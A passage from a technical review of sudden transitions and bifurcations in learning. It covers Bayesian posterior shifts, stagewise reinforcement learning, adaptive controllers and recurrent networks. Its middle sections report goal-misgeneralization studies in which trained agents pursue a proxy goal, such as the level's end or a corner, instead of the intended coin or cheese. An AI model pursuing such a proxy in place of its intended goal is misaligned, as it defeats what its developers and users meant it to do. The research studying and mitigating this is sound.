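where c is a fixed property of the environment. The target is zero if k is greater than c, and ±√(c − k) otherwise.

If c = 0.5, the target leaves zero at λ ≈ 0.40, well before the fold. (The global minimum also switches there, but this is a coincidence, since with c = 0.4 the target would leave zero at λ ≈ 0.44.) The target then moves continuously out to ±0.5 and jumps to ±0.71 at the fold. If c = 0.1, the target stays at zero until the fold, where k jumps across the behavioral border and the target jumps to about ±0.32. If c = −0.1, the target is zero both before and after the fold. The learning bifurcation and what the network forgets are the same in all three environments.

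### Transitions during training and transitions as data grow

Some work on sudden learning uses a different idealization, Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every parameter setting instead of following one. This distribution, the posterior, gives more probability to settings that fit the data, and it can shift abruptly from one region of parameter space to another as the number of examples n increases. Chen and colleagues asked whether these shifts correspond to the sudden drops seen in training.

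They used a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It has to squeeze six features into two dimensions, so it assigns each feature an arrow in the plane. At many of the equilibria of the loss the arrows form regular polygons, some of which leave out one or two features. The posterior weight of a region around such an equilibrium depends on its free energy, which is approximately

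F = nL + h log n + constant,

and a lower F means more weight. Here h is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. It is small when many nearby parameter settings fit almost equally well. The pentagon has h = 7 and a loss of 0.0687, and the hexagon has h = 8.5 and a loss of 0.0482. Since n grows faster than log n, the simpler pentagon can win with few examples, but the more accurate hexagon eventually overtakes it. The formula predicts the switch at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, they found it between 600 and 700.

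They then trained the same network by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. One set of runs used 1,000 examples and started near a four-sided arrangement with high loss. Another set of 400 runs started from samples of the posterior at n = 100. The loss levelled off at values belonging to the equilibria they had already classified, and then dropped. As the loss fell, the estimated h rose.

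Chen and colleagues compared the two processes by checking whether the posterior can switch, as n grows, between the same arrangements that training passes between. They did not compare timing, because there is no established way to convert training steps to examples. Their analysis suggests that six of the eight training transitions they list have a Bayesian counterpart, and it is inconclusive for the other two. They never saw the clearest Bayesian transition, from the pentagon to the hexagon, happen in training, although they allow that it may happen with low probability.

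This asymmetry makes sense given the three-weight example. The posterior depends on how distant regions compare, much as Ziyin and Ueda's analysis compares distant minima, so it can switch between regions even if a high barrier separates them, whereas training has to follow a path from one to the other. A Bayesian transition is therefore weak evidence that a training run will change suddenly, and a drop during training with fixed data is not itself a change in which region has the most posterior mass at that n.

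*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. It replaces the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. The agent is a mouse in an open 11 by 11 grid, and it earns more reward the sooner it reaches a piece of cheese. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere.

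The mouse typically learned in stages. It first moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. It then took a shortest path to the top-left corner, choosing one through the cheese if there was one. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Regret fell quickly between these stages and stayed nearly constant within them. For 25 agents trained with the same settings, the average estimate of h was 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

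The first drop in regret mainly improves the mouse's route, because under both of the first two policies a mouse that doesn't run into the cheese ends up in the corner. The second drop changes its destination. As Elliott and colleagues point out, someone who stopped training during the second stage would have an agent that seeks the corner instead of the cheese. During the final stage h slowly declined, so the parameters were still changing even though the policy barely did.

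The plateaus are less certain to be saddles here than in linear networks. The Bayesian theory compares local minima of the regret, which an exact gradient flow could never leave. So either the plateaus are saddles, or noise in training carries the agent out of the minima. Elliott and colleagues leave open how the posterior relates to stochastic gradient descent.

### Varying the training data and measuring the goal

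Finding a learning bifurcation that matters for goals requires varying a training setting and measuring which goal the agent learns. Langosco, Koch and colleagues made the first well-known attempt in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later put it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the right-hand end.

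This aim is closer to a direction than to a place to stop. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it. The end of an ordinary level is therefore a behavioral target only because the wall stops the agent there.

They then trained a series of agents with different shares of levels in which the coin was placed at random. They tested each agent with randomly placed coins and counted how often it reached the end without the coin. A share of 2% greatly reduced this number, and larger shares reduced it further. They tried nothing between 0 and 2%, so the result doesn't establish a threshold. The coin also had some influence on the agent trained at 0%, which missed it less often than an agent unable to see it would have.

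Other variations had less dramatic results. In a maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the goal at random within a region at the upper right and enlarged that region from size 1 to 16. As the region grew, agents performed better with the goal anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that in CoinRun, varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

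Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) covered much of the missing range in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They trained agents in three mouse-and-maze environments, each with an intended goal and a proxy goal that usually leads to the same behavior. For example, the intended goal might be to reach the cheese, and the proxy to reach the corner where the cheese usually is. They varied α, the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals, from 0.001% to 10%, with 0 and 100% as baselines. With ordinary training, agents in two of the environments pursued the proxy when α was below about 10%. In the third, an α of 1% was enough for agents to pursue the intended goal.

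These changes are steep on a logarithmic scale, but the sweep is not enough to distinguish a jump from a steep slope. The main results are averages over several training runs and 256 test levels, which can make a jump look gradual or hide two distinct groups of agents. The sweep also includes no settings between 10% and 100%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found some evidence of a gradual change in a further test, where they took a single agent for each setting and moved the cheese around a fixed maze. Agents trained with a higher α succeeded for a larger proportion of cheese positions, and success did not spread from the corner to every position at once.

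A steep threshold in α doesn't require a bifurcation anyway. Suppose the strength s of the tendency to follow the cheese is again a product of two weights, and only the distinguishing levels train it:

L = (α/2)(1 − s)², s' = 2αs(1 − s).

For every positive α, training from a small positive s eventually brings s to 1. But starting from s = 0.0001, it takes 4.6/α units of time to reach 0.5. If every run stops after 50 units, s ends at 0.1 when α is 7.0% and at 0.9 when α is 11.4%, which would look like a threshold at an α of about 9%. Doubling the length of training would halve this apparent threshold.

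Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a related result without assuming any particular learning process. They scale rewards so that the best possible return is at most 1, and suppose that training is only guaranteed to get within ε of the optimum. A policy that pursues the proxy on every level can then be good enough if α is no larger than ε, so the critical share depends on how thoroughly one trains. When they trained agents for substantially longer in the environment with the 1% threshold, the agents became slightly more robust, as the two-weight model predicts. The effect was small, so training time is probably not the whole explanation.

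They also tested methods that use an adversary to select levels where the agent has high regret. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary tends to choose levels that expose this, and this raises the effective α during the run. In the cheese-and-corner environment, all of these methods produced the intended goal at a nominal share of 1%. The nominal share is therefore a poor control parameter for such methods, because the mixture of levels the agent trains on depends on what it has learned so far.

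Elliott and colleagues ran a narrower sweep and recorded when each stage began. They trained 14 or 15 agents at each of twelve combinations of two parameters. The first was the share of episodes that place the cheese uniformly at random, which ranged from 40% to 70%. The second was the discount factor, which determines how strongly the agent prefers early rewards and took three values. The start time of the second stage increased smoothly with both parameters, and a linear formula predicted it to within about 9%. At some combinations the agents skipped the second stage and went directly from random up-or-left moves to seeking the cheese, although at one of these only some of the agents did.

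This is a qualitative change in the course of training, but not evidence of a learning bifurcation. For any share strictly between 0 and 100%, the same policies are best, namely those that go straight to the cheese. Going to the corner becomes equally good only at exactly 0%. The settings in the sweep affect whether the agent pursues the corner before it learns to go to the cheese, and for how long.

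All these sweeps trained separate agents at each setting. A more direct test for a fold would be to take one agent that has learned the intended goal and keep training it while slowly lowering α and then raising it again. If the agent's goal changes at a lower α on the way down than on the way up, and the gap persists when the sweep is slower, the learning process probably has two competing attractors. If the gap keeps shrinking as the sweep slows, the threshold more likely depends on training time.

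## Agents that learn while they act

In every case so far, the parameters either stayed fixed while the agent acted or changed slowly enough for its behavior to settle as they moved. Adaptive control, a branch of engineering, studies controllers that adjust their own parameters while they run, usually because the designer doesn't know exactly what they will have to control. The parameters of such a controller are part of the state, so learning and behavior form one dynamical system instead of two. The agent, its environment and its parameters settle together into the attractors of that system.

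### A controller that adjusts its own gain

Suppose a quantity x grows at the rate a when left alone, and a controller should bring it to zero. The designer doesn't know a. The controller pushes back with strength kx and raises the gain k for as long as x differs from zero:

x' = (a − k)x, k' = x².

If we hold k fixed, only the first equation is left, and it describes ordinary closed-loop behavior. The equilibrium at zero is unstable when k is below a and stable when k is above a.

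If k is free to move, the sum (k − a)² + x² is constant because its derivative is 2(k − a)x² + 2(a − k)x² = 0. Every orbit is therefore an arc of a circle centered on k = a, x = 0. With a = 1 and a start at x = 1, k = 0, the circle has radius √2. The state grows to 1.41 as k reaches 1, at t ≈ 0.62, and then shrinks toward zero. Learning stops at k = 2.41. The gain has moved from a value at which zero is unstable to one at which it is stable, although no external control parameter has changed.

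The frozen analysis correctly predicts that x peaks when k = a, but it doesn't give the height of the peak or the final gain, which depend on the starting point. Starting at x = 0.01 leads to a peak of 1.00 at t ≈ 5.3 and a final gain of 2.00. A smaller initial error mainly delays the peak and barely lowers it.

Later disturbances also have a lasting effect on the gain. If something pushes x to 0.5 after k has settled at 2.41, x returns to zero but k ends at 2.50. Because k does not return to its earlier value, no single resting point of the joint system is an attractor in the strict sense.

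### Bifurcation without parameters

Since k stops changing when x = 0, every point on the line x = 0 is an equilibrium. These equilibria are stable above k = a and unstable below it. In a standard bifurcation, k is a constant, and each orbit stays at its own value of k. Here the orbits move from the unstable part of the line to the stable part.

Mathematicians call this a bifurcation without parameters. Liebscher (2010), in *Dynamics near manifolds of equilibria of codimension one and bifurcation without parameters*, uses the term when a line or surface of equilibria stops attracting or repelling at a definite rate and the nearby state space does not divide into layers that orbits never leave. In classical theory, the constant parameter provides those layers. Liebscher attributes the difference to a drift in the direction of the supposed parameter. Fiedler (2003) covers several versions,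 including one in which a single eigenvalue passes through zero, as it does here, and one in which a pair of imaginary eigenvalues appears. The theory originated outside the study of learning, and Fiedler, Liebscher and Alexander (1998), in *Generic Hopf bifurcation from lines of equilibria without parameters*, list coupled oscillators and shock waves among their motivations.

Reversing the learning rule, so that k' = −x², allows a large enough push to destabilize the agent. The frozen behavior at each k is the same as before, but (k − a)² − x² now stays constant and the orbits are hyperbolas. With a = 1 and k = 2, the agent recovers from a push to x = 0.9, and k falls to 1.44. After a push to x = 1.1, k falls through 1 and x eventually grows without limit. A controller frozen at k = 2 would recover from either push, so testing it would not reveal that the learning agent can become unstable.

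### A leak creates a new target

The original rule can only raise k, so repeated disturbances push it higher and higher. A common remedy is a leak, which pulls the gain back toward zero:

k' = x² − σk.

For small positive σ, nearly all of the line of equilibria disappears. What remains is an unstable equilibrium at x = 0, k = 0 and a new one at

k = a, x = √(σa),

along with its mirror image at −√(σa). For a = 1 and σ = 0.01, the agent settles at x = 0.1.

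No frozen controller has 0.1 as an attractor. With k below 1, x moves away from zero; with k above 1, it goes to zero; and with k exactly 1, it stays where it is. The target of 0.1 comes from the balance between learning and the leak, and quadrupling σ moves it to 0.2. Changing the learning rule can therefore change where the agent ends up without changing the behavior of any frozen controller.

We can check that the new target attracts every positive starting value of x. The quantity

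E = ½(k − a)² + ½x² − σa ln x

falls at the rate σ(k − a)², much as friction drains energy from a pendulum. Without the leak, E is constant, which gives back the circles.

*Hybrid Bifurcations* (2023) studies this kind of change when the loss of stability involves imaginary eigenvalues. At one value of an external parameter, a line of equilibria has a bifurcation without parameters. At other values, the line vanishes and leaves a classical branch of solutions. In the controller, σ is the external parameter, and the branch x = √(σa) starts at the point where the line lost stability. The joint system can also bifurcate as the environment changes. If a rises through zero at a fixed positive σ, the resting point at x = 0 loses stability in a pitchfork bifurcation, and the two targets at ±√(σa) appear.

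The agent approaches its new target in bursts. From x = 1 and k = 0, the first burst again peaks at about 1.41 and raises the gain k to about 2.37. Then x falls to around 10⁻²³ at its lowest, and k decays. At t ≈ 89, k drops below 1 and zero becomes unstable, but x is still too small for its growth to be visible. The second burst comes at t ≈ 214, after k has fallen to 0.30, and peaks at 0.71. A third follows about 120 time units later and reaches 0.48. The bursts gradually turn into an oscillation around 0.1 with a period of about 44 units, whose amplitude takes about 200 units to shrink by a factor of e.

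The long gap before the second burst is the same delay that occurs in a slowly driven pitchfork bifurcation, and noise shortens it in the same way. If small disturbances keep x from falling below 0.001, the second burst comes at about t = 125 and reaches only about 0.3.

Judging such an agent from its recent behavior is risky. At t = 150, the undisturbed agent has kept x practically at zero for well over a hundred time units, but its gain is only about 0.55. If a copy's gain were frozen at that moment, the slightest push would make x run away. In the agent that is still learning, x would also grow at first, but this growth would raise the gain, which would bring x back down.

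### Bursting, drift and chaos in adaptive control

Engineers encountered bursts of this kind in practical algorithms. Anderson's paper *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) analyzes several well-known methods for estimating the coefficients of a linear system, and shows that in some cases the system's variables burst and then decay. According to Espana and Praly (1993), Anderson suggested that when there are random disturbances, bursts result from reference signals that are not "persistently exciting", meaning that they don't vary enough to keep the parameters identified. Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* treats deterministic and stochastic mechanisms separately, so we can't identify the cause from a burst alone.

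The theorems that guaranteed stability still allowed bursts. Mareels (1986) explains in *Dynamics of Adaptive Control* that the standard results showed that all signals stay bounded and the controller eventually meets its objective, if the designer has assumed the right kind of system. But measurement noise or a computer's rounding errors could cause unacceptably large deviations. Persistently exciting signals remove this sensitivity, though they don't protect the controller if the designer has assumed the wrong kind of system.

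Even with a leak, an adaptive controller can behave chaotically. Kuznetsov and Piccardi (1994), in *Bifurcations and chaos in a periodically forced prototype adaptive control system*, studied a simple controller with a leak and a periodic disturbance or reference signal. Theory guarantees that every trajectory stays bounded, but they followed the bifurcations of the low-period solutions numerically and found that the periodic input can also lead to chaos, irregular motion that depends extremely sensitively on the starting point.

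Mareels and Bitmead's *Nonlinear dynamics in adaptive control* (1986) shows what can happen when the designer's model is too simple. Mareels works out the example in detail. The output y at step n follows

yₙ = a yₙ₋₁ + b yₙ₋₂ + uₙ₋₁,

where u is the control, but the designer has left out the b term. At every step the controller estimates a from the latest data and applies u = −ây, where â is the estimate. The estimate absorbs the missing term:

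âₙ = a + b yₙ₋₂/yₙ₋₁.

For negative b, Mareels proves that from almost every starting point the estimate ends up alternating between a + √(|b|/2) and a − √(|b|/2). The size of the output is multiplied at each step by a factor that approaches √(2|b|). The output therefore goes to zero if b is between −½ and 0, even though the estimate never settles, and diverges if b is below −½.

When a = 0 and b = −0.8, a case Mareels also simulated, the estimate alternates between about 0.63 and −0.63. If we freeze the estimate at either value, the output shrinks to about 0.89 times its size per step on average. When the controller alternates between the two values, the output grows to about 1.26 times its size per step. The agent is therefore unstable even though both fixed controllers are stable, and testing either controller alone could not reveal this.

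The evidence for chaos at positive b is weaker. In simulations, the gain varies erratically, but the output still goes to zero when b is below ½. Mareels argues from a theorem and numerically computed curves that repeatedly applying the update rule produces chaotic orbits, but he only conjectures that chaos governs the long-run behavior from almost every starting point. The limit of ½ depends on that conjecture and on an average that he computed numerically. If he is right, a controller can reliably reach its objective while its parameter varies chaotically and occasionally exceeds any fixed bound.

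Bifurcations can also make the learning itself fail. In *Bifurcation analysis of drift instabilities in adaptive control*, Golden and Ydstie (1991) identified three routes to instability in a model-reference controller, which adjusts itself so that the controlled system imitates a chosen model. In one, a change of sign reverses the direction of the gradient, and the estimate drifts without limit. Another begins with a high control or adaptation gain and passes through period doublings, in which a cycle gives way to one twice as long, before the whole system becomes unstable. They call their list partial, and it covers one kind of controller, so it does not show how often these failures occur in practice. Praly (1989) cites a 1988 analysis by Golden and Ydstie as a way to get more precise local results than his own method, which starts from a simplified "frozen system" and adds a small perturbation.

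### When the two-level description works

Engineers still analyze behavior and learning separately when adaptation is slow. For this, Mareels also requires that the parameters specify a stabilizing controller at all times and that the behavior stay close to what the designer wants, so that the errors driving the learning remain small.

Slow learning does not help if the first requirement is not met. If the original controller learns 100 times more slowly, so that k' = 0.01x², and starts again from x = 1 and k = 0 with a = 1, the peak of x rises from 1.41 to 10.05. This is because x grows until k reaches 1, and k now takes longer to do so.

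Even from a stabilizing start, the approximation breaks down near a behavioral bifurcation, as it did for the mass near its fold. A frozen controller with k above a takes about 1/(k − a) to settle. If learning moves k at speed r, then during one settling time k covers a fraction of roughly r/(k − a)² of its remaining distance to the border. In the leaking controller with a = 1 and σ = 0.01, that fraction is 2% when k = 2 and about 110% when k = 1.1. At k = 1.1, k is changing too fast for x to settle, even though the learning rule is as slow as before.

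Slower learning narrows this zone but never removes it. The width is proportional to √r here, so learning a hundred times more slowly makes the zone ten times narrower. Near a fold the width scales as r^(2/3), so the same slowdown makes it about twenty times narrower.

Slow adaptation itself can also be unstable. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) describe a slow drift instability that does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters. Showing that the controller is stable at each fixed parameter setting does not rule out this instability, so one also has to check where the learning rule takes the parameters.

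Training in episodes avoids part of the problem if the parameters stay fixed within each episode, because each episode then has a well-defined closed-loop behavior however large the updates between episodes are. For an agent that learns continuously, one can save frozen copies of the agent at intervals and give each the same push as the live agent. If the copies and the live agent settle in different places, the tests on frozen copies measure a different target from the one the agent has while it learns.

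## Recurrent networks: bifurcations detected during training

A recurrent network is a dynamical system even without an environment, because it computes each internal state z from the previous one, z_t = f(z_{t−1}; θ). This makes recurrent networks the best-studied case of bifurcations during training. Researchers can save the weights θ at every training step, compute each saved network's fixed points (states that f leaves unchanged) and cycles, and find the step at which one appeared, disappeared or changed stability.

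Most of these networks run alone or on recorded inputs. Their attractors are forms of internal activity, such as a rhythm or a stored pattern, so the attractors are goals only by analogy. The mathematics of behavioral bifurcations still applies, with the network's state replacing the joint state of agent and environment. Training moves the weights across a bifurcation boundary, so these are bifurcations of the network's dynamics, not of the learning process.

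### A jump in a single unit

Eisenmann and colleagues trace the subject to Doya, who pointed out in 1992 that training can take even a one-unit network through a fold. As an example, take the unit

z_t = tanh(2z_{t−1} + b)

and let training slowly raise the bias b from zero. The unit starts at its lower stable fixed point, −0.96. This point creeps up to −0.71 and disappears when b passes 0.533, and the state then moves to 0.99. If the loss compares the settled output with a desired value, the loss jumps too. As with the mass on its track, some desired values are out of reach, here those between −0.71 and 0.71.

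Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio connected such jumps with exploding gradients, which grow very large as training traces an error back through many time steps. A common remedy is gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient before each update. Clipping limits how far the weights move in one step, but it does not remove the cliff in the loss.

We can find every fixed point of a single unit with a little algebra. For larger networks, the usual numerical searches return approximate fixed points and are not designed to find cycles, so we can easily miss a bifurcation.

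### Networks whose bifurcations can be computed exactly

Eisenmann and colleagues avoid this problem by using a piecewise-linear network,

z_t = A z_{t−1} + W max(z_{t−1}, 0) + h.

Here A and W are matrices of weights, h is a vector of biases, and max(z, 0) replaces every negative entry of z with zero. Once we know which entries of z are positive, the rule is linear. A network with N units therefore has 2^N linear regions, and a fixed point in any region solves a set of linear equations.

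This structure lets Eisenmann and colleagues prove their two results about diverging and vanishing gradients. The gradient diverges at a degenerate transcritical bifurcation, where a stable state runs off to infinity. A single unit with a positive state shows why. If

z_t = a z_{t−1} + 1,

the fixed point is 1/(1 − a), and its slope with respect to a is 1/(1 − a)². At a = 0.9 the fixed point is 10 and the slope is 100. At a = 0.99 the fixed point is 100 and the slope is 10,000. From a = 1 onward there is no positive fixed point, and the state grows without limit.

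The slope diverges only as the number of steps grows without limit. If the unit starts at zero with a = 1 and runs for 100 steps, its state reaches 100 and the slope is 4,950.

The gradient vanishes at a border-collision bifurcation, where a stable state reaches the border between two linear regions. Suppose a unit follows z_t = 0.5z_{t−1} + h when its state is negative and z_t = −1.5z_{t−1} + h when it is positive. For negative h, it settles at 2h. The slope of this fixed point with respect to the weight 0.5 is 4h, which shrinks from −0.4 at h = −0.1 to −0.04 at h = −0.01 and reaches zero at the border. The reason is that the weight multiplies the unit's state, and at the border that state is zero. (The slope with respect to the bias h stays at 2, so in this example only the gradients for the weights vanish.)

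When h becomes positive, the fixed point loses its stability and the unit starts to alternate between two values, which are about −0.03 and 0.09 at h = 0.1. The attractor changes from a resting state to an oscillation without a jump, because the oscillation starts with zero amplitude. Eisenmann and colleagues say that border collisions can also make the loss jump, so we can't tell from a vanishing gradient whether the loss will jump.

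Their results hold for networks of any size, with or without inputs, as long as the state starts in the basin of the affected attractor.

### Searching for cycles

Finding bifurcations during real training runs requires finding all the attractors at each step. A cycle of length k visits k points, and each point can lie in any of the 2^N regions, so there are about 2^(Nk) combinations to check. For a cycle of length 10 in a two-unit network, that is about a million combinations.

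Eisenmann and colleagues search for cycles of k points by assigning each point a region at random and solving the linear equations for the cycle that would result. If every point lies in its assigned region, the cycle is real. If not, the search uses the regions where the points landed as its next guess. After a set number of failures, it starts again from a new random guess.

In two-unit networks, the number of combinations the search examined before finding a cycle grew only about linearly with the cycle's length. In tests on larger networks built to contain one known fixed point, the computation needed usually grew far more slowly than it would for checking every region. The solutions are exact, but the search is heuristic. It finds everything if it runs for long enough, but a short run can miss a cycle.

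### From a toy example to a recorded neuron

Eisenmann and colleagues first trained a small network to reproduce a cycle of 16 states. They let training adjust only two parameters, so they could draw the entire loss surface and compute the bifurcation curves to overlay on it. The curves lay along the cliffs in the loss. In both training runs they plotted, the loss jumped and the gradient rose suddenly as the parameters crossed a curve.

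They then trained a larger network on membrane voltage recordings from a rodent cortical neuron. This network had 6 state variables, 20 hidden units, 272 parameters and about a million linear regions. After successful training, it had a stable cycle of 39 states that corresponded to the neuron's spiking.

The loss curve contained several steep jumps, one of which Eisenmann and colleagues traced to a degenerate transcritical bifurcation. Shortly before the jump, the network produced voltage traces much like the recorded ones. At the bifurcation, its state diverged toward minus infinity and the learned behavior disappeared.

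This is good evidence that a bifurcation can destroy a learned attractor in a network too large to visualize, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Estimating the frequency would require classifying every loss jump in many runs and counting the bifurcations that didn't affect the loss.

### How teacher forcing keeps the gradient finite

Generalized teacher forcing takes a weighted average of the network's own state, with weight 1 − α, and a state inferred from the data, with weight α. This multiplies any disturbance to the network's state by an extra factor of 1 − α at each step.

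Let r be the sum of the norms of A and W, an upper bound on how much the network can amplify a disturbance in one step. If r is greater than 1, any α between 1 − 1/r and 1 rules out the degenerate transcritical bifurcation and the gradient divergence that comes with it. For r = 1.25, that range is 0.2 to 1. If r is at most 1, any α between 0 and 1 works. The proof of this condition does not cover border collisions.

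In an example with ten units and a two-dimensional cycle, training without the method produced several sharp jumps in the loss that were associated with bifurcations, even with gradient clipping. With α = 0.1, the loss curve was smooth.

However, the guarantee holds only while the network receives the data. A unit with a = 1.1 and α = 0.2 multiplies its past state by 0.88 during training, so it stays bounded. When the unit runs without the data, the factor returns to 1.1 and the state diverges. Training on good data will usually push a below 1, but a smooth loss curve alone doesn't show that this has happened.

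### Why learning narrows near a bifurcation

Hazelden and Shea-Brown studied what a large gradient does to a task in smooth networks, a question that the analysis of gradients in piecewise-linear networks leaves open. They started with how the effect of a parameter change builds up over time.

Suppose a small parameter change pushes the state by one unit at each step, and the network multiplies the accumulated effect s by a factor q from one step to the next:

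s_{t+1} = q s_t + 1.

If q is 0.5, s levels off at 2, and if q is 0.99, it levels off at 100. At q = 1, where a fold or a pitchfork occurs, old pushes never decay and s grows in proportion to t.

We can measure the sensitivity of a whole run by squaring the effect at each of the T steps, adding up the squares and taking the square root. At q = 1, the result grows as T^(3/2), from about 580 for 100 steps to about 4,600 for 400 steps, so a run four times as long is eight times as sensitive. At q = 0.5, a run four times as long is only twice as sensitive. The T^(3/2) law holds only if the parameter keeps pushing the state by a nonzero, bounded amount. In nonlinear networks, the growth slows once the state moves onto a new stable branch.

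This growth occurs in one direction of the network's state space, or in two if the bifurcation turns a fixed point into a rotation around a closed loop. Let μ be the combination of weights that controls the bifurcation, and let S be the sensitivity of the motion along the critical direction to μ, measured over the whole run. Hazelden and Shea-Brown approximate the network's full response to its weights by this critical response alone. They prove that the relative error is at most

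η + M_μ/S + M_R/(mS).

η measures how strongly the neglected terms depend on the critical motion, which shrinks as the weights and states approach the bifurcation. M_μ is an upper bound on the remaining response to μ, M_R is an upper bound on the response to all other combinations of weights, and m is a lower bound on how strongly the weights affect μ.

For example, with η = 0.02, M_μ = M_R = 1 and m = 0.5, the error is at most 32% if S is 10 and at most 5% if S is 100. The theorem applies only if the bifurcation is isolated, the sampled states stay close to it, the responses in every other direction are bounded, and the critical response is large enough to dominate them. Training can cross a bifurcation without meeting these conditions, for instance if the states in the training data stay far from the fixed point involved.

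Hazelden and Shea-Brown checked the approximation in 32-unit networks built to contain each of five standard bifurcations. They measured the response to all 1,056 weights and biases. Close to the bifurcation, the response was almost entirely one-dimensional in four cases and two-dimensional for the closed loop. The error in the predicted response ranged from about 0.7% to 8.4%. These results confirm the theorem in favorable conditions, but they don't show that ordinary training produces such conditions, because the bifurcations were placed deliberately.

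### A task that improves while another gets worse

When one direction dominates, one task can get worse while the total loss falls, as the earlier formula for several tasks implies.

Hazelden and Shea-Brown trained a network on two tasks that used the same two-dimensional output. In one task, starting states in two outer groups had to settle at two different fixed points, and in the other, those in a central group had to approach a closed orbit. The network learned the fixed points at around step 8,800, when the loss for that task dropped abruptly and the loss for the orbit task rose. The orbit took much longer to learn. The network eventually learned both tasks, so it had enough capacity for them from the start.

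The theory correctly predicted whether each loss would rise or fall in most of the main events. It failed badly in a few, where directions other than the critical one probably also mattered.

Rescaling only the most sensitive direction before each update left the large swings in the loss, but rescaling the three most sensitive directions removed them. The experiment didn't identify the three directions individually, so it doesn't show whether one corresponds to the fixed points and the other two to the orbit.

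Hazelden and Shea-Brown then studied a network that had learned 15 short cognitive tasks. This time they kept the weights fixed and varied an input signal between its values during the response and memory periods. In one memory task, the network has a single stable fixed point at the response value. Near the memory value, it has a ring of nearly neutral fixed points that can hold a remembered stimulus. Sensitivity to the weights peaked in the range of inputs where the fixed points changed.

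The control parameter in that experiment is an input, so the experiment isn't evidence of a bifurcation during training. It does suggest a way to look for one with less computation, because estimating the sensitivity doesn't require finding every fixed point. A peak in the sensitivity would show where to look more closely, though it wouldn't prove that a bifurcation occurred.

### Memories that form and disappear

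The studies so far treat bifurcations mainly as a problem for training, but a network that starts with one attractor needs them to store several separate patterns as attractors. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (Essex, Janson and colleagues, 2025) follows this process in a network of 81 neurons.

In a Hopfield network, each memory is an attractor. To recall one, the network starts from a distorted version of the pattern and settles. The network in this study learned by a Hebbian rule, which adjusts each connection according to the joint activity of the two neurons it links:

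ω_ij' = (F(x_i)F(x_j) − ω_ij)/300.

Here x_i is the state of neuron i, ω_ij is the weight between neurons i and j, and F is an S-shaped function. The rule uses no loss function or gradient, so its effects do not depend on exploding or vanishing gradients.

The neurons and weights change together, as in an adaptive controller. This combined system has no bifurcations when its settings are fixed. Essex and colleagues therefore froze the weights at a training time t, switched off the input and ran the network in a separate time variable. They could then treat t as the control parameter and study how the frozen network's attractors depended on it.

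During training, the network received six random patterns in turn, each for 12 units of time. At first the frozen network had only one attractor, with every neuron at zero. At t = 6.5 this attractor lost its stability in a pitchfork, and two new ones appeared. A pair of folds at t = 22.9 raised the number to four, and further folds at t ≈ 35.9 raised it to eight. (The folds come in pairs because the network's equations treat a state and its mirror image alike.)

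Attractors also disappeared. At t = 200, Essex and colleagues found only two attractors, one for the third pattern and one shared by the other five. By t = 500, the fifth and sixth patterns had attractors of their own. Near t = 509, two attractors collided with saddles and disappeared, and two new ones formed near t = 522. By t = 2,000, the fifth pattern no longer had its own attractor.

At the end of training (t = 6,000), some attractors still did not correspond to any training pattern. With a different set of six random patterns, the same procedure gave each pattern its own attractor. The number of memories therefore depends on which patterns the network is trained on, even when they come from the same distribution.

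Essex and colleagues then switched to a new set of patterns. At t ≈ 6,065, an attractor that held a memory from the old set disappeared in a fold. One pass through the new patterns takes 72 units of time, so the memory was gone before the first pass ended. Losing an old task while training on a new one is called catastrophic forgetting. In this network, it occurred through the same kind of bifurcation as the forgetting within a single task.

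The evidence for these folds is strong because the researchers followed the fixed points as they met and disappeared. They also propose that forgetting during a single task happens when the weights cross back over the border they crossed when the memory formed. In a three-neuron network, the researchers computed the whole border and saw the weights cross it outward at t ≈ 48, back at t ≈ 52 and outward again at t ≈ 79. In the 81-neuron network, which has 3,240 separate weights, they computed only one cross-section of one border, so the repeated crossing there is an inference from how much the weights oscillate and how close together the borders seem to be.

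### Networks in which bifurcations and loss jumps did not coincide

In *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (2019), Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues computed the attractors of several networks throughout training and saw no connection between bifurcations and jumps in performance. Eisenmann and colleagues cite this as contrary evidence, and also cite Rehmer and Kroll, who did observe large gradients at bifurcation boundaries.

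The finding is a brief remark about three examples, not a systematic test, but the examples are worth describing because they include both jumps and bifurcations.

Ribeiro and colleagues compared three kinds of network. The first was an LSTM, a standard recurrent network with gates that control what it stores. The second was a stable LSTM, whose weights they restricted so that any two states move closer together under the same input, which means it can have only one fixed point under a constant input. The third was an orthogonal network, whose recurrent weights neither amplify nor shrink the state.

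In the simplest task, the network received a constant input and had to produce a sine wave of the corresponding frequency for 400 steps, with squared error as the loss. During training, a fixed point in the LSTM lost stability and an oscillation appeared. The LSTM's final error was 0.0048. The stable LSTM couldn't oscillate and ended with an error of 0.49, barely better than the 0.5 it would get by always outputting zero. The orthogonal network reached 0.0041, although its constraint rules out the bifurcation that occurred in the LSTM.

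The next task was to remember the order of two symbols in sequences of 50 to 500 steps. The LSTM gained new fixed points, while the orthogonal network's existing cloud of fixed points moved without any bifurcation. At length 200, the LSTM and the orthogonal network both succeeded, while the stable LSTM was close to chance. At length 300, the LSTM was also at chance, but the orthogonal network still got 99.5% right. A network can therefore learn a long-memory task without crossing a bifurcation.

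Training the LSTM on these two tasks was unsteady, with many jumps. When Ribeiro and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles, the loss curve was very smooth, even though the network went through bifurcations to periodic and chaotic attractors.

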